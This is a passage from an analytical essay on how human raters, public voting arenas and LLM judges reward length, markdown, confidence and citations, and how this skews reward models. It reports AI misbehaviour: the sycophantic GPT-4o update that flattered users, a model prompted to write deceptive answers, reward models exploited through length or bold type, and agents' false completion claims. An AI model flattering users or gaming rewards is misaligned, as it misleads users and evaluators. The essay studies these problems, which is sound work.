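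First impressions may also explain why overall scores are a poor guide to accuracy. Hosking and colleagues had one group of workers mark ten types of error and another give the same outputs an overall score, then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less, perhaps because the scorers hadn't noticed them.

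If so, asking raters to look for errors first might help. The workers who had marked errors then gave an overall score, and for almost every type of error their scores tracked the errors more closely than the other group's did. Hosking and colleagues interpret this as priming, meaning that the list of errors changed what people looked for when they scored the answer. But the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so a worker who disliked an answer could have marked more errors in it and scored it lower even if the list had no influence.

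The average scores moved by at most 0.13 on the five-point scale, but the top-ranked model changed. Workers who hadn't seen the list rated the model Falcon just ahead of MPT, 3.79 to 3.76. Those who had seen it rated MPT ahead, 3.77 to 3.66, and also reported more errors in Falcon's answers. Gaps this small could be due to chance, but developers often compare models that are about this close.

Wu and Aji tried a related remedy, asking raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. It worked when GPT-4 was the rater. When GPT-4 gave a single verdict, it rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, by 1206 to 1096. On accuracy alone, it put the short correct answers ahead, by 1158 to 993. But a separate question about accuracy is little use if raters don't check the facts, and the crowd raters didn't improve. On accuracy, they gave short correct answers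 963 and short answers with several major errors 955.

### Answers written to persuade

Training can amplify agreement with a user's false belief if raters favor it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested whether people can tell a persuasive falsehood from a correction in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that ostriches bury their heads in the sand. For each one, crowd workers saw a user's message stating the misconception, an answer that endorsed it, and an answer that explained why it was wrong. Five workers compared each pair of answers, with instructions not to look anything up.

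Workers usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, assigned to the misconception being true.

The researchers deliberately made the test severe. They told a model to deceive people subtly, had it write 4,096 answers endorsing each misconception, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The corrections came from a plain request to refute the belief, with no selection. The result shows how raters might cope with a capable model that is trying to mislead them, but not how often they would choose the wrong answer between two ordinary ones.

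The experiment also doesn't test flattery, because the workers were not the users who held the beliefs and had no stake in being told they were right. Sharma and colleagues chose outside raters, expecting them to be more reliable, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are worse at judging replies to their own mistakes.

The difficulty scale also has a weakness. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their "misconceptions" may be true. Any true ones would probably be rated among the hardest, since Claude 2 would tend to give them a higher probability of being true. Workers who preferred the answer that endorsed them would have been right, so some of the apparent decline in the workers' judgment would come from mistakes in the list.

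### Markdown

Markdown is the simple markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. It suits a clean experiment because the same sentences can appear with or without it. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) took pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. For 30 of the pairs, he and a volunteer each picked the version they would rather read and use, with the order shuffled separately for each person. He also gave the pairs to five LLM judges, which are language models asked to pick the better answer.

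| Judge | Chose markdown | Chose prose |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, combined | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

When a model's figures don't add up to 100%, it called the remaining pairs ties or gave no usable verdict. Four of the five models, all from 2024 or 2025, chose markdown much more often than the two people did. Soumik defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers don't share, and concludes that these four models are biased.

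The people chose markdown in 34 of 60 verdicts, or 57%. The standard error is √(0.567 × 0.433 / 60) ≈ 0.064, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 69%. Soumik rounds the margin of error to 13 points, which puts the upper end at 70%. Both intervals are consistent with a slight preference for prose, no preference, or a preference for markdown of more than two to one.

Even that interval is too narrow for a claim about people in general, because it treats the 60 verdicts as if they came from 60 people. They came from two, who chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time. An interval for the average person, calculated from those two percentages with the usual formula, covers the whole range from 0% to 100%. Soumik reasonably excluded the answers of a third volunteer, who chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. The remaining two agreed on 53% of the pairs, close to what chance would give.

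A true rate of 57% also wouldn't mean that people are free of the bias. In the previous section's example, with β = 0.25, training on a 56% preference for longer answers produced a model that wrote them 73% of the time. The study gives good reason to think that its two readers didn't show the bias nearly every time, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. It can't establish whether people in general have a bias large enough to matter in training.

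The models' preference may also be partly justified. It was strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, where Claude Sonnet 4 showed no preference. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read. Testing this would require knowing what people prefer for each kind of question, and two readers and 30 pairs are too few to show that.

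Other recent studies of human readers change the whole style of a text at once. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication* (2026) had people compare scientific texts by human authors with a language model's paraphrases of them. Readers favored the paraphrases for clarity and excitement, with a moderate effect size. They split on trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favoring the human text and others strongly favoring the paraphrase. If ratings of AI answers follow the same pattern, averaging over raters would hide this split, and a reward model trained on the pooled labels would learn the average preference.

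Most of these readers also guessed, without much certainty, which text came from a language model, and they tended to express negative views of such writing. Their answers may therefore partly reflect their opinion of AI.

*Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) matched articles for length, a common confound, at about 350 words for human authors and 335 for the model. Readers, who weren't told that AI was involved, rated pairs of articles that addressed the same false claim. Length can't explain a preference in this design, but the choice of facts could explain it as easily as the style, because each article was written independently.

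### Effects in people and effects in machines

The strongest causal evidence in people is for the effect of confident wording. People think an answer is more likely to be right when its explanation sounds more confident, even if the answer itself stays the same. In Hosking's study, crowd workers also reported fewer errors in assertive answers, but the content of those answers changed too. The mismatched prompts provide evidence of a halo effect, because they made people see factual errors that had nothing to do with the mismatch.

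There is causal evidence that longer explanations raise people's confidence without making them better judges. It is less clear whether people choose a padded answer over a concise one with the same information, because the short answers in Wu and Aji's experiment also contained less information.

Soumik came closer to that test with LLM judges, using 50 pairs in which a model had expanded an answer without adding new facts. The share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In 16 of the pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, so even this is not a pure test of padding. Still, the models clearly differ in their preferences about length, and a result from one is a poor guide to another, let alone to people.

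The evidence for a strong preference for markdown comes from machine judges, and Soumik's two human readers don't settle whether people share it. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) also found style biases in LLM judges, using scientific ideas rewritten in different styles with the same substance. These results matter for training when developers use LLM judges instead of human raters, but they can't replace an experiment on people.

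Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, note that few studies have looked for biases in human ratings. They argue that if the goal is to agree with people, developers should correct LLM judges relative to human preferences, because removing a preference that people and models share would make them agree less. They are right about agreement, but a judge corrected this way will also reproduce any mistake that people make consistently, such as trusting an answer more because its explanation is longer.

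## Voting records and deployed systems

The experiments so far controlled what differed between two answers, but they used few raters, who judged answers to questions that someone else had chosen. Public voting sites have many more raters, who ask their own questions, but the sites don't control how the answers differ. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched one such site, Chatbot Arena, in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for one. The site later became LMArena and then Arena, and in June 2026 it reported more than 82 million votes (Arena, 2026).

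The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn votes into a ranking, giving one score to each AI model instead of one to each answer. An AI model that gives long answers may win because of their length, their quality or both, and the score doesn't separate the two.

### How style control works

LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, introduced style control in August 2024. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the method adds differences in style to the regression, beside the identity of the two models:

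log-odds that A's answer wins = [β(A) − β(B)] + γ × (difference in style)

β is a model's strength and stays the same in every vote. γ is the effect of a style feature and stays the same for every model. LMSYS used four features, each with its own γ: length in tokens, and the numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold phrases.

LMSYS calculated the difference in each feature as (A − B) / (A + B), where A and B are the two answers' values for that feature. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then rescaled the differences so that one unit is one standard deviation across the votes.

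The regression can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the difference in length between two models varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose model A usually writes twice as much as model B. If A usually wins, the reason could be its length or its quality. But on some prompts A writes three times as much as B, and on others no more than B. If A wins more often when the gap is wide, γ for length is positive.

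| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The coefficient of 0.249 means that when two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the longer answer wins with probability sigmoid(0.249), or 56%, which is equivalent to 43 points on the site's rating scale. The change is smaller when one model is much stronger. For example, a model that would have won 90% of the time wins 92% with the same increase in length. The coefficient is close to the invented weight of 0.25 in the earlier training example, but that weight applied to the absolute length of one model's answers, while LMSYS measured relative differences between two models.

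Formatting has a much larger coefficient when the regression leaves out length, because answers with many lists also tend to be long. With length included, an answer that leads by one standard deviation in lists, headers and bold type together wins only about 52% of the time.

Small coefficients still moved some models a long way in the ranking, in which several models can share a place:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
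|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On difficult prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed 6th overall and rose only from 4th to 3rd on difficult prompts. Models move this far because many have similar scores and because each model's style is consistent, so a model that uses heavy formatting gains a little in nearly every vote.

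LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational. Working through a reasoning question step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better, and the regression can attribute some of that improvement to length. A model that writes more because it reasons more carefully would then score lower than it should. A style-controlled score estimates how a model would do if its answers matched its opponent's in length and formatting. The more length and formatting help the reader, the less accurately that score measures substance.

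In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the regression, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for very positive answers, −0.043 for negative ones, and about zero for emoji. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the models that gave them may also have been wordier or more capable. The small coefficients don't prove that voters ignore tone, since a rare tone gets a small standardized coefficient even if voters react to it strongly.

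Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat negative ones 65% of the time. In LMArena's example of a very negative answer, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model replies that this never happened and the question is nonsense. If other answers with this label are similar, voters sometimes reward a blunt correction, at least when they don't hold the false belief themselves.

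### Answers with citations

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of regression to models that search the web and cite what they find. Between March 18 and May 8, 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Users asked for a simple fact in only about a fifth of the prompts. In most of the others, they asked for analysis, recommendations or help with a problem.

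To check that users weren't voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the user's choice as correct, but they point out that only the user knows what the prompt was for.

The length coefficient was 0.334, so an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one wins about 58% of the time. For factual lookups, the coefficient was 0.156, which corresponds to a 54% win rate. Voters who simply equated length with quality would have no reason to care less about length when looking up a date or a name. Some of the overall effect may therefore be a sensible preference for detail on questions that need it.

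The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, or about 55%. To test whether it mattered what the citations supported, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to split answers into claims and compare each claim with its cited page. Because of the cost, they did this for only about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.285 for the number of claims that the cited page supported and 0.273 for the number of claims to which it was irrelevant. The number of claims that the page contradicted had no significant effect. They conclude that users don't distinguish supporting from irrelevant citations and may be influenced by the mere presence of citations.

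They also call their analysis "purely correlational rather than causal", and the two coefficients have other possible explanations. An answer with more claims has more opportunities for both kinds of citation, so both counts may partly measure how much information the answer contains. Many of the irrelevant citations were also near misses, such as a page on a related topic or a claim that went slightly beyond its source, and a user would have to open the page to notice. Contradictions could have shown no effect because users didn't check, or because a sample of 800 was too small to detect one. Still, these votes give no evidence that irrelevant citations made users less likely to prefer a model's answer.

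Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media were slightly more likely to win votes (coefficients between 0.057 and 0.073), while answers that cited Wikipedia were slightly less likely to (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues read the rejected answers that cited Wikipedia and found that the articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events. If that explains the negative coefficient, voters were penalizing answers for citing unsuitable articles rather than for citing a reputable source.

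*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) included length and citation count in one regression on the same votes, and both had significant positive coefficients. In the 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited at least one news outlet, length still had a significant effect, but citation count and the outlets' political leaning and quality did not. Citation count may have lost significance because the sample was smaller, or because having any visible sources makes more difference than having more of them. The second explanation would fit an experiment by Li and Aral, cited by Yang, in which adding citations increased trust even when they were invalid or irrelevant.

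Citations are only part of the reason people prefer models with web search. Miroyan and colleagues also entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary arena with and without search, and turned off its inline citations so that they couldn't sway the vote. Over 544 comparisons, the two versions did about equally well overall, but voters significantly preferred the search version for factual lookups, probably because of what the search had found.

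### Researchers as voters

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature. The voters in its first phase were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site had 20,832 votes by January 2026. Both models in a pair receive the same 30 passages from papers, and each writes an answer with citations. The site instructs the models not to use markdown, and a language model then makes the formatting of their answers consistent.

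The researchers' votes produced smaller coefficients than the public's:

| | Chatbot Arena | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | – | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | – | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | – | 0.273 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |

A length coefficient of 0.141 means that the longer answer wins about 54% of the time. Zhao and colleagues infer that their site has less length bias and more reliable votes. A small length coefficient is weak evidence of reliability, since careful voters may have good reasons to prefer a fuller answer. Better evidence is that a second expert from a closely related field, judging the same pairs, agreed with the original voter 82% of the time. When the original voters judged pairs again after at least two weeks, they repeated their choice 94% of the time.

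Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, but Search Arena didn't, so the negative coefficient for bad citations doesn't necessarily contradict Search Arena's findings. The coefficient would be negative even if researchers ignored irrelevant citations, as long as they strongly penalized contradicting ones. The votes show that researchers preferred answers whose citations supported the text, but not that they objected to the irrelevant citations that the public seemed to accept.

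### The same votes, analyzed again

In August 2026, Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalyzed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, leaving out ties and answers without citations. They used a mixed-effects model, a regression in which the effect of a feature such as length can differ by pair of models, subject or type of question. They report the average change in the chance that a voter picks an answer when its lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation.

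They measure citation diversity by Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each source's share of the answer's citations. Four citations to four different papers have an entropy of 2, and four to the same paper have an entropy of 0. More diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, and content that the other answer lacked raised it by 4.2 points. More citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Length had no significant effect (−1.2 points, 95% confidence interval −3.4 to +1.0).

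Zhao and colleagues had found a slightly positive effect of citation count on the same site. The results most likely differ because Hou and colleagues held diversity constant. When an answer adds citations without becoming more diverse, it is mostly citing the same papers again. Researchers may like additional sources but dislike repeated ones, and a regression that includes only the number of citations combines the two effects.

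Length is a similar case. A coefficient of 0.141 corresponds to about 3.5 points between evenly matched answers, well above the upper end of the new interval. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured length on different scales, but the gap is too wide for noise in the estimate alone to explain. Longer answers usually contain more that the other answer lacks, and Hou and colleagues included that content as a separate feature. The researchers may therefore have been voting for the additional content rather than for length.

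That result doesn't extend to experts in general. Hou and colleagues also analyzed ResearchQA, in which 31 annotators who had or were studying for PhDs compared answers to research questions. One standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points, far more than in any of the public arenas. The annotators again preferred fewer but more diverse citations, and they marked answers down by 10.1 points when the inline citations didn't match the reference list.

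However, the 21.4 points may not be an effect of length. The dataset has only 169 usable comparisons, all between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression doesn't include which model wrote which answer. If one model usually wrote answers that were both longer and better, the estimated effect of length would include the effect of their quality. Style control includes the models' identities to prevent this.

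Hou and colleagues had four language models judge the same pairs of answers. On SciArena, where people had no significant preference about length, an additional standard deviation of length raised an answer's chances of being chosen by 9 to 11 points with Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Length made no difference to the choices of Skywork, the only one of the four trained as a reward model, but more citations lowered an answer's chances by 12.8 points. On ResearchQA, none of the four significantly penalized the mismatched reference lists that people disliked. A developer who replaced these experts with any of the four models would train on different preferences.

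### Do experts vote differently?

The gap between the Search Arena and SciArena coefficients can't measure the effect of expertise, because the two arenas differ in their voters, models, questions and interface. Expertise is still the obvious explanation for the gap. A researcher can tell whether a paragraph adds anything and may already know the paper it cites. When Wu and Aji had experts and crowd raters judge the same answers, the experts also marked major errors down more.

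Access to sources doesn't explain much by itself, because voters in both arenas could look up what an answer cited. How the models got their sources matters more. In Search Arena, each model did its own search, and one with a larger search budget could find and cite more pages, so an answer with more citations might have had more research behind it. In SciArena, both models worked from the same 30 passages, so extra citations were little indication that a model had found more. This difference alone could make the number of citations matter less to SciArena voters, even if the same people voted in both arenas.

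The type of question can change the coefficient on length. For factual lookups, length mattered about as little to Search Arena's voters as it did to the researchers in SciArena. But SciArena's questions aren't lookups. A third are requests for an explanation of a concept and a quarter are about the state of the art in a field, and we might expect readers to want longer answers to both. This makes SciArena's low coefficient more surprising and is some evidence that expertise has a real effect.

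The coefficients also depend on how large one standard deviation of length is in each dataset. SciArena's answers may vary less in length than Search Arena's, because both models have the same passages and instructions. One standard deviation would then be a smaller difference in length, so the coefficient would be smaller even if researchers cared about each additional sentence as much as other voters do. SciArena's plain text probably matters less, because the length coefficient in Chatbot Arena fell only from 0.267 to 0.249 when LMSYS controlled for formatting.

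The choice of statistical model affects the results at least as much as the choice of voters. One analysis of researchers' votes found a preference for length and more citations, while another analysis of votes from the same site found no preference for length and a preference for fewer citations. Nobody has run the second type of analysis on Search Arena, so the public's preference for length might also shrink once the regression included the additional content. The best-supported difference between researchers and the public is that researchers favor citations that support the text, but even this depends on a language model's labels and on how each study grouped them.

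### Thumbs-up clicks and GPT-4o

Arena votes are mostly used to rank models, but companies also train models on feedback from their own users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In a post of May 2, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

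A hypothetical example shows how a new signal can have this effect while the old one stays the same. Suppose the main reward gives flattering answers 0.2 points less than candid ones, and a reward based on clicks gives them 0.5 points more. If clicks make up 20% of the total, flattery scores 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06, and training discourages it. At 40%, it scores +0.08, and training encourages it. The sign changes at about 29%, so a developer could increase the weight of user feedback several times without trouble before one more increase produces a very different model.

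OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its offline evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests, the small share of users given the new version seemed to like it. But a test that measures whether users like a model can't detect a fault that they like. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

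The post is OpenAI's early diagnosis of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment. The update also included changes related to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI suspected that the changes had together caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI didn't estimate how much the clicks contributed. But people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are judging replies to their own messages, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect the bias toward agreement to be strongest.

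### Llama 4 Maverick and the criticism of public voting

Earlier that month, Meta had announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version", not the model that Meta released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its policies. TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version ranked far below its rivals.

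The experimental version dropped in rank when LMArena controlled for style and sentiment that April, so part of its appeal was presentation. The difference in rank between the two versions doesn't measure how much, because Meta may have changed more than the style. The downloadable version also came 37th of the 38 models with enough votes to rank in SciArena, where plain text and expert voters gave presentation little chance to help.

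The incident added to broader criticism of the site. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that billions of dollars of investment were being judged by its scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, warns that developers may overfit to whatever wins votes without improving the technology. It also criticizes unequal access to voting data and the practice of testing many private versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

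Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions inflates its score, even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions are each scored with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high by luck. If the versions differ, the developer also ends up with the one that voters like most, whatever their reason.

LMArena replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that one developer's choice to test more wasn't unfair to the others. LMArena (2025) had presented its 300 or more evaluations of unreleased models as a benefit to the community, which got to try them early. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in September 2025 the site began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as preliminary until they received enough new votes after public release. It also began removing votes from users with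 statistically abnormal voting patterns.

New votes should correct the part of a score that came from luck, but not the part that came from a preference new voters share with the old ones. If voters prefer wordy answers and a developer picked the wordiest of 27 versions because it won the most votes, that version should keep winning after release.

Other operators describe similar problems. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) present the French government's arena, which had collected over 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of its data in French. They warn that long, confident or chatty answers with many emoji may win against concise or cautious ones with equally good information, and that this effect is hard to separate from users' true preferences. Some users may not read both answers before voting, and others may type short prompts to test the models instead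 of asking for something they need.

Termignon and colleagues don't estimate how large these effects are. They publish the votes so that others can. But the site requires no account and collects no data on age, education or profession, so nobody can use the votes to compare lay and expert voters. They also suspect that people prefer faster models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a rival leaderboard, includes loading time in its regression along with length and markdown.

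### What Arena does now

Arena still publishes a style-controlled ranking for text. In 2026, andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent model was missing from the ranking's public dataset, and a maintainer added the model by hand. For search, Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because it had noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently and wanted to study this first. Length and citations can therefore raise a model's search ranking without any correction.

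In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chats into two-model comparisons partway through. Arena found two new biases in the resulting votes. Users favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to its regression.

The advantage for models from the same company suggests that what a rater has already read from a model affects the next judgment. Users may be used to a style, or related models may be better at continuing each other's conversations. The regression removes the advantage from the ranking in either case, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. A developer that collects preference pairs during conversations with its own model could have the same bias in its data.

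Since July 2026, Arena has also offered a ranking that combines votes with the accuracy of the claims in the answers. Arena labeled more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons and 40,000 search comparisons, counting a claim as true if credible sources on the internet support it. Factuality has a weight of 25% in the ranking. Arena says that a model will be essentially unable to reach the top if it is inaccurate or if people find it unhelpful. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), users have to select this ranking from a menu of filters, so the default order still doesn't include factuality.

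For AI agents, Arena measures behavior as well as votes. Its agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the agent's files or have to correct it. An index added in October tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims that a task is complete. These measures depend less on how persuasive the final message sounds, although a user who believes a false report of success will still download the file.

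Votes have also gained new uses. Arena's *Multimodal Max* (2026) describes a router, based on more than 5 million votes, that chooses which model answers a user and is now the default in direct chat. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records that on July 30 the site introduced AutoEvals, which rank models with reward models based on millions of users' preferences. A new model can then receive a score before anyone has voted on it. Unless Arena corrects for style, those reward models will have learned the voters' preference for longer answers, and a developer could raise its model's score by making answers longer, even if no one has read them.

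## Audits of preference data and reward models

A reward model trained on people's choices may copy their preference for long answers at its original strength or exaggerate it. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time, a reward model that copies them scores the longer answer 0.24 higher, while one that exaggerates might score it 1 point higher, which predicts that raters pick it 73% of the time. Both models score the longer answer higher in every such pair, so an audit that only counts which answer scored higher would report that each model prefers the longer answer 100% of the time. Researchers often use this count, so some of their most striking percentages are compatible with a model that copies raters' preference without exaggerating it.

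### A reward made of length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) looked for a bias toward longer answers in three public preference datasets and in the reward models they trained on each.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Human raters | Upvotes on question-and-answer sites | A language model, prompted to write a better and a worse answer |
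| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The correlation between reward score and length is measured across eight answers to the same prompt. It was strongest for WebGPT, the dataset whose raters had the weakest preference for longer answers. This does not necessarily mean that the reward model exaggerated that preference, because a correlation measures how closely the score follows length, not how much the score rises with length. The WebGPT reward model was only modestly better than chance at predicting which answer raters preferred. If it could detect little else about an answer, length would account for most of the variation in its scores even if it gave length no more weight than the raters did.

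Singhal and colleagues then used the reward models to train versions of Llama 7B, an open language model from Meta. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers had started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

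Next they discarded the reward model and used a formula that gives the highest reward to answers of a chosen length L:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won against the starting model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
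| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Singhal and colleagues found that training a model with a reward based only on length, which can't distinguish a true sentence from a false one, worked about as well as training it with a model of human preferences. The judges were simulated raters built on OpenAI's models, which can favor length themselves, but that bias can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won less than half the time, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suspect that the penalty for straying from the starting model helped, because it discourages repetition and leaves the model to lengthen its answers by describing more. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The result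 therefore counts heavily against three early reward models, but it doesn't show that padding alone satisfies a judge.

They also tried to remove the length bias from the data by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the new reward model no longer favored length, but its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On Stack, accuracy was a respectable 61.9%, and a language model trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers that beat those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so the reward model must have learned to prefer length from something other than how often longer answers won.

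The study's best evidence that reward models exaggerate the preference for length comes from tracking individual pairs through training. The models gave the two answers in most pairs similar scores. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most of the pairs that the models ranked wrongly by a wide margin. Counting how often the longer answer wins doesn't measure the size of these gaps. A model that only reproduced a 56% preference for longer answers would not produce large gaps because of length, unless that preference was much stronger in pairs with a large difference in length. Singhal and colleagues think that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, dominates what the model learns.

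### Labels that hardly favor length

Some human labels show almost no bias toward longer, more positive or more polite answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, April 2026) examined HH-RLHF, the preference data that Anthropic released from its early work on helpful and harmless assistants. Chosen texts averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words, and most pairs differed very little in length. The raters' choices had a correlation of 0.02 with sentiment and −0.01 with polite phrases.

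Relative to the length of the answers, the gap is probably larger than the averages of 956 and 940 characters suggest, because those averages seem to cover whole conversations. The sample entries that Oprea and Bâra print include the whole conversation, and the two versions differ only in the last reply. They also classify 72–73% of both chosen and rejected texts as containing a refusal, which is more plausible for whole conversations than for single replies. The shared text adds the same amount to both averages, so the 16-character difference doesn't change, but the replies themselves may average only a few hundred characters.

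An average also doesn't show how often the longer reply won, which Singhal and colleagues counted. Raters might prefer longer replies to ordinary requests and shorter ones to harmful requests, and these preferences would partly cancel out in a pooled average. Even so, HH-RLHF is a reason not to assume that every reward model that favors longer replies learned to do so from a strong preference among raters.

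Oprea and Bâra found that weak features could still be useful to a reward model. When they gave their best model the length of each text as a separate input, its AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.77. Also adding toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt raised it to 0.84. They attribute this to interactions, in which a feature that predicts little by itself helps when combined with others.

### How a hundred pairs can tilt a reward model

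Unlike length, formatting is absent from many answers, so a reward model may learn about it from few examples. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) counted formats in the answers from about 50,000 human votes on Chatbot Arena. Lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred answers and 31.7% of rejected ones, and bold type in 7.6% and 4.5%. The gaps were wider on the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, at 57.2% against 43.0% for lists and 32.1% against 9.3% for bold. The paper concludes that GPT-4's preference is usually stronger than people's. However, the two sets of answers were different, and AlpacaEval compares every model's answers with GPT-4's own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect.

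FsfairX, the reward model that narrowly favored the false answer about autumn leaves, scored the version with bold type higher in 95.5% of 200 test pairs. In its training data, bold type appeared in 2.4% of preferred answers and 1.7% of rejected ones. The win rate can mislead because it leaves out the size of the margin. A model that had learned only the slight preference in the data would also score the bold version higher nearly every time, by a margin as small as the one on the leaf question.

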